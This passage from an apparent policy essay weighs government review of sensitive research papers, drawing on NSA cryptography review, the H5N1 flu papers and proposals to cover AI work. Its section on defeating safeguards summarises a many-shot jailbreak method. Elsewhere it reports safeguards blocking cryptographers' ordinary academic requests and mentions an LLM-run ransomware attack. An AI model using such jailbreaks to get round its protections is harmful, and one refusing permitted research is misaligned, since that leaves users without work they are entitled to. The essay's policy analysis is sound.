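An agency that asks an AI company to withhold a paper while examining the company's next model is close to that limit. If the agency even hinted at a connection between the two, the company would have a good case. But the company would have to sue, and the firms that received the NSA's requests in 2026 have not done so. Outsiders would have more trouble. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused it. An academic who lost access to an AI tool after the NSA spoke privately with its maker would face the same problem.

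The government can restrict publication more through contracts, because people can agree to limits that it could not otherwise impose on them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Frank Snepp's case. But in *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a judge in Washington rejected a review clause covering unclassified university research. The National Institutes of Health had offered Stanford a contract to study an artificial heart device, on condition that researchers give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings and obtain approval if officials objected. The judge held that the clause was an unconstitutional prior restraint and its standards were too vague for researchers to know what they could say.

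That was one trial judge's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it. It draws some support from the Supreme Court, which said the same year that the government has less freedom to control speech through funding conditions at universities. In 2013 the Court added that the government may use a condition to define what it is paying for, but not to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. An agency could probably ask to review a paper that came out of its grant, under clear criteria and a short deadline. It would have a much harder time demanding to see everything else the laboratory writes about AI.

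### The European comparison

The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries including the United Kingdom, allows a government to restrict expression for national security if the restriction is provided for by law and "necessary in a democratic society". European judges therefore don't begin with a near-total bar on such restrictions. They ask whether the restriction is proportionate, meaning roughly that it serves a pressing need and goes no further than that need requires.

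The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to prior restraint in 1991, in a case about *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. It said the convention doesn't forbid prior restraint as such, but judges must examine it with the greatest care. It accepted temporary injunctions against two British newspapers for the period before the book came out in the United States. After that the information was no longer secret, and keeping the injunctions in force violated the newspapers' rights.

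European Union law also explicitly protects scientific research. Under Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected", but other provisions allow proportionate limits. The charter binds member states when they apply EU law, including the export rules on dual-use technology. Germany's constitution protects science more strongly. It lists no grounds for restricting science, so the government has to justify a restriction by another constitutional value, such as the protection of life.

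A short delay while engineers repair a specific weakness would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge in Europe than in the United States. A government would find it harder to justify requiring permission for every paper on powerful AI, because researchers could point to narrower measures that would work. Under the *Spycatcher* ruling, it would also find it very hard to keep any restriction in force once someone had posted the same method abroad.

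## What did earlier government reviews of scientific papers achieve?

In the early 1980s the NSA reviewed several dozen cryptography papers that researchers had submitted voluntarily and objected to two. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to remove details from papers on bird flu, then changed its mind the following spring. Neither review seems to have kept a finding secret permanently. In both cases the reviewers saw the work late, and critics doubted either their expertise or their neutrality.

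### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, governments had kept most serious knowledge of encryption to themselves. According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the two men used no classified material, but the agency regarded their technique as classified. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) reports that some officials thought publishing such work was close to treason.

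In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give the work legal backing, and the government took no action.

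A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. But his reading of the law had some basis. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, conceded in 1979 that the export regulations were ambiguous enough to suggest that scholars needed government review even to publish inside the United States. The State Department issued a clarification the next year.

Two patent applications caused more trouble. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the patent office sent him a secrecy order. The letter gave no reasons, no end date and no information about how to appeal. A group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled voices on the radio. After protests and extensive press coverage,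 officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

Inman called the Davida order a "bureaucratic error", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The NSA probably had the best cryptographers in the country, but its middle managers had asked for the order even though the material had already appeared in the open literature, and nobody above them had checked. Inman set up a committee to review such requests. When its members disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, he asked for secrecy anyway, because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security.

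### Inman's case for protection

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. He indicated that he wanted powers like those the government had over nuclear secrets, which it used against *The Progressive* a few months later.

His two main worries were that American papers on code-breaking might prompt foreign governments to replace codes the NSA could read, and that academics might publish ideas the NSA had built into its own devices, making the devices easier to defeat. A single paper could do damage for decades because cryptographic equipment stayed in use for so long. Wallerstein reports that the agency was then designing codes and equipment to last until 2030, while some machines in service dated from shortly after the Second World War.

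In a January 1979 speech, Inman also proposed that any new power should cover only a small core of critical information, and that the government should have to prove the danger, get a court's approval and compensate anyone who lost money. These conditions would have protected authors better than any that journalists have reported in the NSA's 2026 draft rules.

Outsiders had no way to check how serious the danger was. At a congressional hearing in March 1980, Inman said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication caused the country to lose vital information, but that he could not describe them publicly. He added that academics had so far published nothing new to the government. His agency was more afraid of what academics might find in the next ten years.

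Davida, who sat on the same panel, doubted that officials could restrict applications while leaving theory alone. He said the new microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into working machines overnight. The historian David Kahn thought an attempt to police ideas would do the country more harm than good. Inman agreed that it would be extraordinarily difficult, and didn't think any system would work unless researchers had agreed to it.

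### The voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for such an agreement. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The group had no access to secret evidence. Schwartz suggested that it take on faith, at least provisionally, that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 the members voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without committing to recommend one.

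They proposed a voluntary system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. They decided against a compulsory system partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. The agency would return each manuscript promptly with any changes or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two of its members and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors and journals could ignore the advice of both the agency and the committee.

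Davida refused to sign and wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed more control.

The NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure by 1982, a fairly high turnout in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. It thought two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein says that everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but he doesn't say whether the authors cut anything. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already routinely sending its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

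Defenders of review can fairly point out that the scheme burdened authors very little. The NSA reviewed papers at the same time as the journals and rarely objected. *Cryptography and Export Controls*, a law-review note, proposed replacing the export rules with limited prepublication review, which its author thought could protect national security without violating the First Amendment.

The low number of objections doesn't show how well the scheme protected secrets, because authors who volunteered a paper may have been the ones who expected no trouble. The NSA itself was dissatisfied, mostly because it feared that the scheme would fail to contain a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough. An author could choose not to send it, and even if the NSA received it, the journal's reviewers would have a copy too. The agency expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

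Nobody seems to have ended the arrangement formally. Cryptographers founded an international association and annual conferences in the early 1980s, and the small circle the NSA had dealt with became a large profession, much of it abroad. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who had been a student of Hellman's when Meyer wrote his letter. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

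Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and very few papers that worried the government. The NSA also used cryptography every day and could tell what a paper meant for its own work. AI research as a whole meets none of these conditions. One large conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year. Work on AI code-breaking at three or four companies comes much closer to meeting them.

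### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. The true share is probably lower because mild cases go uncounted. In 2011 two teams showed that the virus could change in ways that let it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

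*Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that had funded both studies. In October the NIH sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts who advise the government but cannot block publication. In 2005 the board had not objected to two papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus, but in December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of the new papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

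In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day moratorium on this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. It covered new experiments, so it did not settle whether the two finished papers should be published.

A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, read revised manuscripts and questioned Kawaoka and Fouchier. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further scientific clarification. The NIH accepted the advice on 20 April.

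*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about seven months after the board's review began, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why the board changed its mind

The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm soon. As they now understood the data, neither team had described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's mutant virus through the air had died. The board had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds.

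The six dissenters found the Rotterdam manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". The modified virus seemed to them as dangerous as its natural parent, which was known to kill people. They also doubted the benefits, because the existing surveillance system was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used a milder virus.

One defence of the review is that it made the authors explain their results properly. If the first manuscripts left a panel of experts with an exaggerated idea of the danger, they would probably have misled other readers too. A less flattering interpretation is that the board reversed itself because its first recommendation had proved impossible to carry out. The board's own findings give this some support, since the majority, alongside its scientific reasons, worried that other countries would see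 the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

Both sides agreed that the review had come too late. The board wrote that officials should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. It had proposed a framework for overseeing this kind of research in 2007 and, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response when the flu papers arrived. Fouchier had followed the safety rules of several authorities for years, and no one told him that he had broken any. Before the board met, he had outlined his method to a hall full of virologists.

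### The failure of partial release

In December the board had wanted the full methods to go to scientists and health officials who needed them. Fouchier guessed this might mean more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts. Both journals' editors insisted that responsible flu researchers had to have the details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* later said his journal leaned towards full publication because nobody had created a way to get the information to those people.

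According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, one paper came from a Dutch laboratory, the other was going to an international journal, and no authority was both able and willing to decide who qualified.

American export controls made it even harder to share a withheld method, because the exemption for published work would not cover it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later article about horsepox, explains that the controls would have kept the H5N1 details from foreign health officials, including members of an international partnership on pandemic flu. Developing countries had agreed to share virus samples through that partnership in return for the benefits of the research, so scientists might have lost their supply of samples if the results had been withheld.

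The board concluded that the need for a way to share sensitive findings selectively had "never been more apparent". Enemark proposes such a system for the European Union. A government would first license an author to send a paper to a foreign journal for peer review only. If the reviewers approved the science but officials still thought publication too risky, the author would name the people abroad who ought to have the paper, and the government would license the author to send it to them. The government would also give the paper to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of running a secret weapons programme.

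Enemark admits that recipients could still pass the paper on. Since nearly every country belongs to the convention, the scheme would also do little to keep a method from a hostile government. It might keep the method from amateurs, who were the main concern of at least one board member in 2011.

Cryptographers have since partly solved this problem with a standing group of outside specialists, which the virologists of 2011 did not have. The group checked Anthropic's lattice results before publication.

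### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. Some officials in The Hague wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no law that allowed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the EU's export rules, which listed this type of flu virus and covered the technology for making it. They said that sending the manuscript to a journal in Washington was an export. No European government had previously required a licence for submitting a paper to an international journal. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

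Fouchier at first said he didn't need a licence. He applied under protest after the government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts, and the minister granted the licence on 27 April 2012. The minister's statement mentioned the freedom to publish, public health and the advice of the American board. This second review seems to have added little to the first.

The European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) blames the licence for the seven-week gap between Kawaoka's publication and Fouchier's. The licence may explain only part of the gap, since it came just a week after the NIH cleared the papers, and the American board had also asked Fouchier for further changes.

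Fouchier's employer had the licence but challenged the requirement in court to find out whether it was lawful. His lawyer argued that the EU rules exempted the paper, both because the methods were already in the public domain and because the study was basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the team had gone beyond known methods, and took the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper as a sign of that. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. The judges added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, since that would undermine the country's duty to stop the spread of biological weapons.

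Almost any paper worth publishing would fail the court's test on the first point, because a scientist who claimed that its method was already public would have to explain why a leading journal would publish it.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on 18 June 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that Fouchier had suffered no damage, because he had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court should not have heard the case. Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, treats the dispute as an example of how seemingly technical export rules involve a choice between conflicting values, and the appeal court left that choice to the ministry.

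The government considered itself vindicated. That October ministers told the Dutch parliament in a written answer that the ruling left the export system intact and that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, 2015). Critics thought very little was settled. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, saw a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis (van der Bruggen, 2015, in *Gain-of-Function Debate*). An author who wanted a ruling would now have to refuse to apply for a licence, or be refused one, and then go to court while the paper remained unpublished. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that he didn't know whether any scientist would dare to publish first and see what happened.

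It also remained unclear whether a Dutch author needed a licence to publish in an EU journal that people outside the EU could read online within minutes of its release.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who watched one of the cryptography group's meetings in 1980, complained that few of its members knew anything about cryptology. He compared this to asking biologists to assess physics. He also doubted that some members were impartial, because they had worked as consultants for the NSA.

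The obvious alternative was to rely on the NSA's own specialists, who understood the papers better than almost anyone but worked for an agency that benefited when foreign codes stayed weak. The agency also wanted a say in who paid for the research. In 1980 Inman told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, that the NSA would like to fund work that Adleman had asked the National Science Foundation to support. Adleman didn't want the money, because he feared that the agency might classify his results and end his funding if he objected.

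In the flu case, the NIH's position was awkward for a different reason. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) notes that the NIH had funded both studies, and it was also the agency that the board advised. After the March vote, Michael Osterholm, a board member, wrote to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got. The twelve members who voted the other way may simply have found the new data convincing. But Osterholm would have had less reason to suspect officials of steering the vote if a separate agency had organised the meeting.

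Scientists have interests too, since a paper in *Science* can make a career, and Enemark thinks it may be healthy that authors don't always decide alone when to submit one. Training in ethics doesn't guarantee a different judgement. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, consulted the code when he planned the project, and concluded that he could do the work while following it.

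The Dutch academy proposed a permanent advisory commission, independent of the government, that scientists could consult at any point in a project. It would have supplied the knowledge of politics and security that virologists lack. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen replied that misuse involves more than exports, and that both offices are part of the government.

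## Which AI research should a review cover?

Review is easiest to justify when officials can name both what is at risk and the kind of result that would endanger it, such as a practical attack on the encryption banks use. Most other AI research is harder to fit into a rule. A new training method, for example, has no particular target, and a definition broad enough to include the important methods would also include much of the field, including safety research.

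A government can define coverage by topic, by what a result would let its readers do, or by the resources the work used. A 2017 paper from Google illustrates the weakness of all three approaches. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

### Lists of topics

An author can check a paper against a list of topics in minutes, and nobody has to predict what readers will do with the paper. But the people who write the list have to predict which topics will become sensitive, often years ahead. In 2017 they would have had little reason to include machine translation, so "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation, would have gone unreviewed.

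A government could list more topics to be safe, but then most of the papers covered would be harmless. A list of topics also can't separate attack from defence, because a paper that breaks a cipher usually has the same subject as one that repairs it.

### Tests of what a result enables

Officials could instead ask to see any result that would help someone cause serious harm. This test is the idea behind the term "dual-use research of concern", and it comes closest to what people worry about. But which research it covers depends heavily on how it defines harm.

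In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics asked its specialist groups about dual-use problems in their fields. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed the group that works on generating text and received 23 replies from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, too few to represent the field. He defined dual use as any unintended consequence that hurts people's lives. Respondents mentioned phishing and disinformation, but also energy use, lost jobs in creative work and less variety in language. Two saw no point in the question, and one compared it to asking about the dangers of a hammer or a kitchen sink. A government that adopted this definition would have to read nearly every paper. van Miltenburg also mentions a narrower definition, intentional and harmful reuse, which would exclude several of the respondents' concerns.

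Even a narrow definition requires reviewers to predict what a piece of research will lead to. The transformer made possible most of the AI abilities that now worry governments, but only after years of further work by other people, and no reviewer could have shown from the manuscript that this would happen. Biologists have more experience with such judgements, yet the US advisory board on biosecurity reversed its position on the bird flu studies in about four months.

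### Thresholds on resources

A threshold on computing power needs much less judgement, because authors usually know which chips they used and for how long. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such a threshold would work. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of computing operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware the researchers had.

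This is the source of Scher's figure that about half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. The table shows five of Barnett's examples, with hardware converted at roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second per H100.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits words into reusable pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
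| Transformer (2017) | Relates every word in a text to the others | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

The transformer team trained all its models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A threshold of eight H100s would have required review of only one of these five papers, the one on ZeRO. If the government had counted operations instead, it would have missed ZeRO too. A quarter of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, because they make the same mathematics run faster, which researchers can confirm with a short test.

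Barnett studied limits on researchers' computing power, not rules for publishing papers, and concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. The figure is at least as discouraging for a review, since half of the innovations that turned out to matter would have reached the public without an official reading them, while many researchers running large but harmless experiments would have had to apply.

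There are reasons to be cautious about the figure. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so the researchers used more computing power than Barnett could count. He also left out closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the later stages of training, which have produced much recent progress. Requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of computing power, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and a threshold would work better than it would have in the past.

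Scher gives another reason to expect this. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which are worth keeping. A threshold might cover the paper that confirms an idea at full scale, but by then the small-scale paper that introduced it could have been public for a year.

A computing threshold is almost useless for code-breaking. Finding an attack may take a powerful model, but a mathematician can sometimes check and use the result with very little computing.

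### What biology does, and whether AI can copy it

Biology research has a policy that combines lists with a test. The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern named 15 microbes and toxins, including the viruses that cause Ebola and smallpox. It also named seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. A project needed closer attention only if it involved something from both lists. Someone then had to judge whether the results could be directly misused. The government has since changed the lists, which it applies mainly through funding.

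Reviewing only projects that involve both a listed virus and a listed experiment excludes a lot of harmless work with little effort. Counting bird flu cases in ducks needs no review because it isn't a listed experiment, and neither does making a harmless plant virus spread faster, because the virus isn't listed. Experts can then spend their time on the few projects that remain.

The lists can still miss important research. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a probably extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The method could help someone rebuild smallpox, but horsepox was not one of the 15 agents, so the American policy would not have covered the project even in the United States.

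AI has no accepted equivalent of these lists. The table shows what one might look like, with targets instead of microbes and types of results instead of experiments.

| Research | Possible target | Possible result that triggers review |
|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking | Encryption in wide use | An attack that is practical on existing computers |
| Software flaws | Power grids, hospitals and similar systems | Automated intrusion that needs no expert |
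| Biological design | Listed microbes and toxins | More harmful designs, or designs that escape detection |
| Defeating safeguards | Released models' protections against mass harm | A reliable method that developers have not yet blocked |
| Training methods | None | A large gain in ability or efficiency |
| Hiding AI development | Inspection systems, if a treaty creates them | Training that inspectors cannot detect |

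The row for training methods has no target, which is a serious problem. Without one, the whole decision depends on predicting how large a gain will be, and combining the lists saves no work.

### Code-breaking

The NSA's reported draft rules would cover AI-backed code-breaking. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further on 8 December 2026, proposing that governments might reserve certain dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay against such restrictions by a University of Michigan cryptographer, describes the proposal as part of a rapid escalation.

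This category has the clearest boundary of the six. Few people do the research, a government agency understands it well, and readers could use a practical attack immediately. Even some opponents of the pauses accept limited secrecy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. She has unusual expertise in the field, but also a commercial interest, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

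Castro points out that cryptographers learn which systems to trust by attacking them, which is an argument against wide coverage. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own tests on the same grounds. A list that simply included "AI-assisted code-breaking" would cover research that put no existing system in danger, such as two earlier results that Anthropic published in July 2026. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) identifies the company's Mythos model as the source of both. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was still only a candidate for adoption. The other was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Researchers attack versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling to measure the full cipher's safety margin.

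A rule covering only practical attacks on systems in use would exempt theoretical results, but it would be hard to apply. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that mathematicians can weaken an assumption behind a cipher without breaking the cipher. Even a proof that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve in theory, might not matter much if the solving method were slow. Officials would need cryptographers to work out a result's consequences before they knew whether the rule applied. The rule would also miss papers that each made an attack slightly easier, until one made it practical.

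Anthropic has already tried to write a definition. On the day of Smith's proposal, it barred the use of its models to crack encryption, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* reported. Under the new policy, users may not work on "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography" or on solutions to the hard mathematics that keeps it secure. The policy doesn't cover publishing papers, but like the biology rules, it specifies a target and a type of result. It isn't aimed at people who look for bugs in cryptographic code or add encryption to an app.

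Anthropic nevertheless concedes, in a passage that Grubbs quotes, that its safeguards may block permitted work, including cipher design, number theory and computational complexity theory. It expects them to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus models, but cryptographers are presumably a tiny share of users, and much of their work could be affected. Grubbs has heard from colleagues that AI models now refuse their ordinary academic requests. He expects poorly designed safeguards to hinder the engineers replacing the weakened encryption, who also have to study the attacks.

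### Finding software flaws

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, suggest an approach borrowed from biology, in which review boards at research institutions would assess, before publication, how far a new security model might spread dangerous abilities. They think a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay in an isolated laboratory. They are more concerned with tools than with papers, but papers in this field are often published together with the tools they describe.

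Their case rests partly on how fast the field has moved. In early 2025 experimental AI agents could match junior penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In July 2026 researchers documented the first ransomware attack that a language model had carried out from start to finish. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. They also point out that almost anybody can afford to run an existing language model, whereas a laboratory for making pathogens is expensive. Even a small improvement with no scientific novelty can therefore be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper, and a panel that looked only for breakthroughs would miss it.

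In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control such research by topic, adding software for breaking into computers to their shared control list. The controls hindered security specialists who needed to share flaws across borders or take part in international bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Researchers, bounty platforms and large software companies protested from 2015 to 2017. The United States declined to adopt the control as first written, and its scope became narrower.

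An AI review could easily repeat that mistake, because an intruder and the person who repairs a flaw can use the same program to find it. Happe and colleagues suggest withholding a tool if it helps attackers much more than defenders. That is a better test than whether the tool could ever help an attacker, since nearly every good security tool could. Applying it would require reviewers who know how quickly hospitals or power companies can install a repair. University ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in studies, so they would need new members with this knowledge.

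### Biological design tools and data

In 2024 the US government encouraged but did not require research institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous microbe or toxin. Rules for this category can borrow more from existing rules than those for any other AI category, because lists of dangerous microbes already exist. For example, a review could cover a model tuned to help make a listed virus more transmissible, but exclude general work on protein design.

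The difficulty is that the general methods may be the more powerful ones. A program that designs proteins to bind to a target in the body can help a drug company or a poisoner, and the paper describing it may never mention a toxin. In 2022, drug-discovery researchers showed how easily a model can be switched from one use to the other. They changed a model that penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded them instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

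A review might be more precise if it covered data instead of methods, since a data set of viral genomes identifies the viruses in it. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for their model, which writes DNA sequences. Officials could ask to review new measurements of which mutations make such a virus more dangerous before they are published, but vaccine designers and health agencies want the same measurements.

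Such a review would cover some defensive work. In a 2025 study, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins and found that some of the new versions got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team helped the suppliers improve the software before publishing the result, and restricted access to the most sensitive data. Any sensible definition of sensitive research would include this study. But the suppliers learned about the problem from this research, so reviewers should not presume that work covered by the review will be refused publication.

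### Defeating safeguards

Nobody seems to have formally proposed government review of jailbreaking papers, but the US government treated one jailbreak as a national security matter when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Readers often need no technical skill to copy a jailbreak, so supporters of review could argue that publishing a reliable one gives every reader the model's dangerous abilities, however carefully the developer has blocked them.

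On the other hand, a developer can often fix the weakness, which nobody can do for a microbe. Telling developers first and giving them time to respond before publishing would prevent much of the harm without government review. Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it confidentially told competitors about a jailbreak that works by filling a prompt with many examples of harmful answers, then published the method.

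Jailbreaking is also one of the main ways to test whether safety training works, so almost everything in this category is safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites five works to support its claim that current models cannot resist jailbreaks, and uses the claim to argue for much stricter controls on AI. If a review had kept such papers private, governments would have had less evidence that controls were needed. Companies would also have an interest in a rule that let them call an embarrassing test too dangerous to publish.

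### Training methods, and the proposal for a treaty

The same draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for covering training methods. Scher, Barnett and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

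The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored sites or to evade the limits on computing power
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
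- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain free if it didn't advance general abilities.

Every restricted activity would be either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to an international office for review. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach, host or publish it. Publication review would therefore matter only for controlled research. Scher lists such review among 28 possible ways to check countries' compliance.

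The international office, called the Research Controls division, would decide what belonged in each group. Every member country would send it a representative. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could redraw them as technology changed, including at a researcher's request. Scher and colleagues compare its role to that of the US agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret.

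Each country would also need its own agency to explain the categories to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from people who had made a restricted discovery by accident. To check for secret work, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The draft doesn't set the penalties, but Scher thinks they could include prison. He estimates that work on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

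Governments would review research because limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. According to an estimate Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary improvement, and a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

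This argument is coherent if one accepts the goal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but the draft doesn't assign any of the four kinds of research to the controlled or the banned group. Scher's later paper also leaves the boundary open. A body that doesn't exist yet would have to make the hardest decisions, and researchers can't judge from the draft whether their own work would be legal.

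The wording would also be hard to apply to real papers. To decide in 2017 whether the transformer would "significantly increase model capabilities", the division would have needed to know what people learned over the next several years. It could avoid missing such papers by controlling every paper on a new training method, but then it would have to read thousands of papers.

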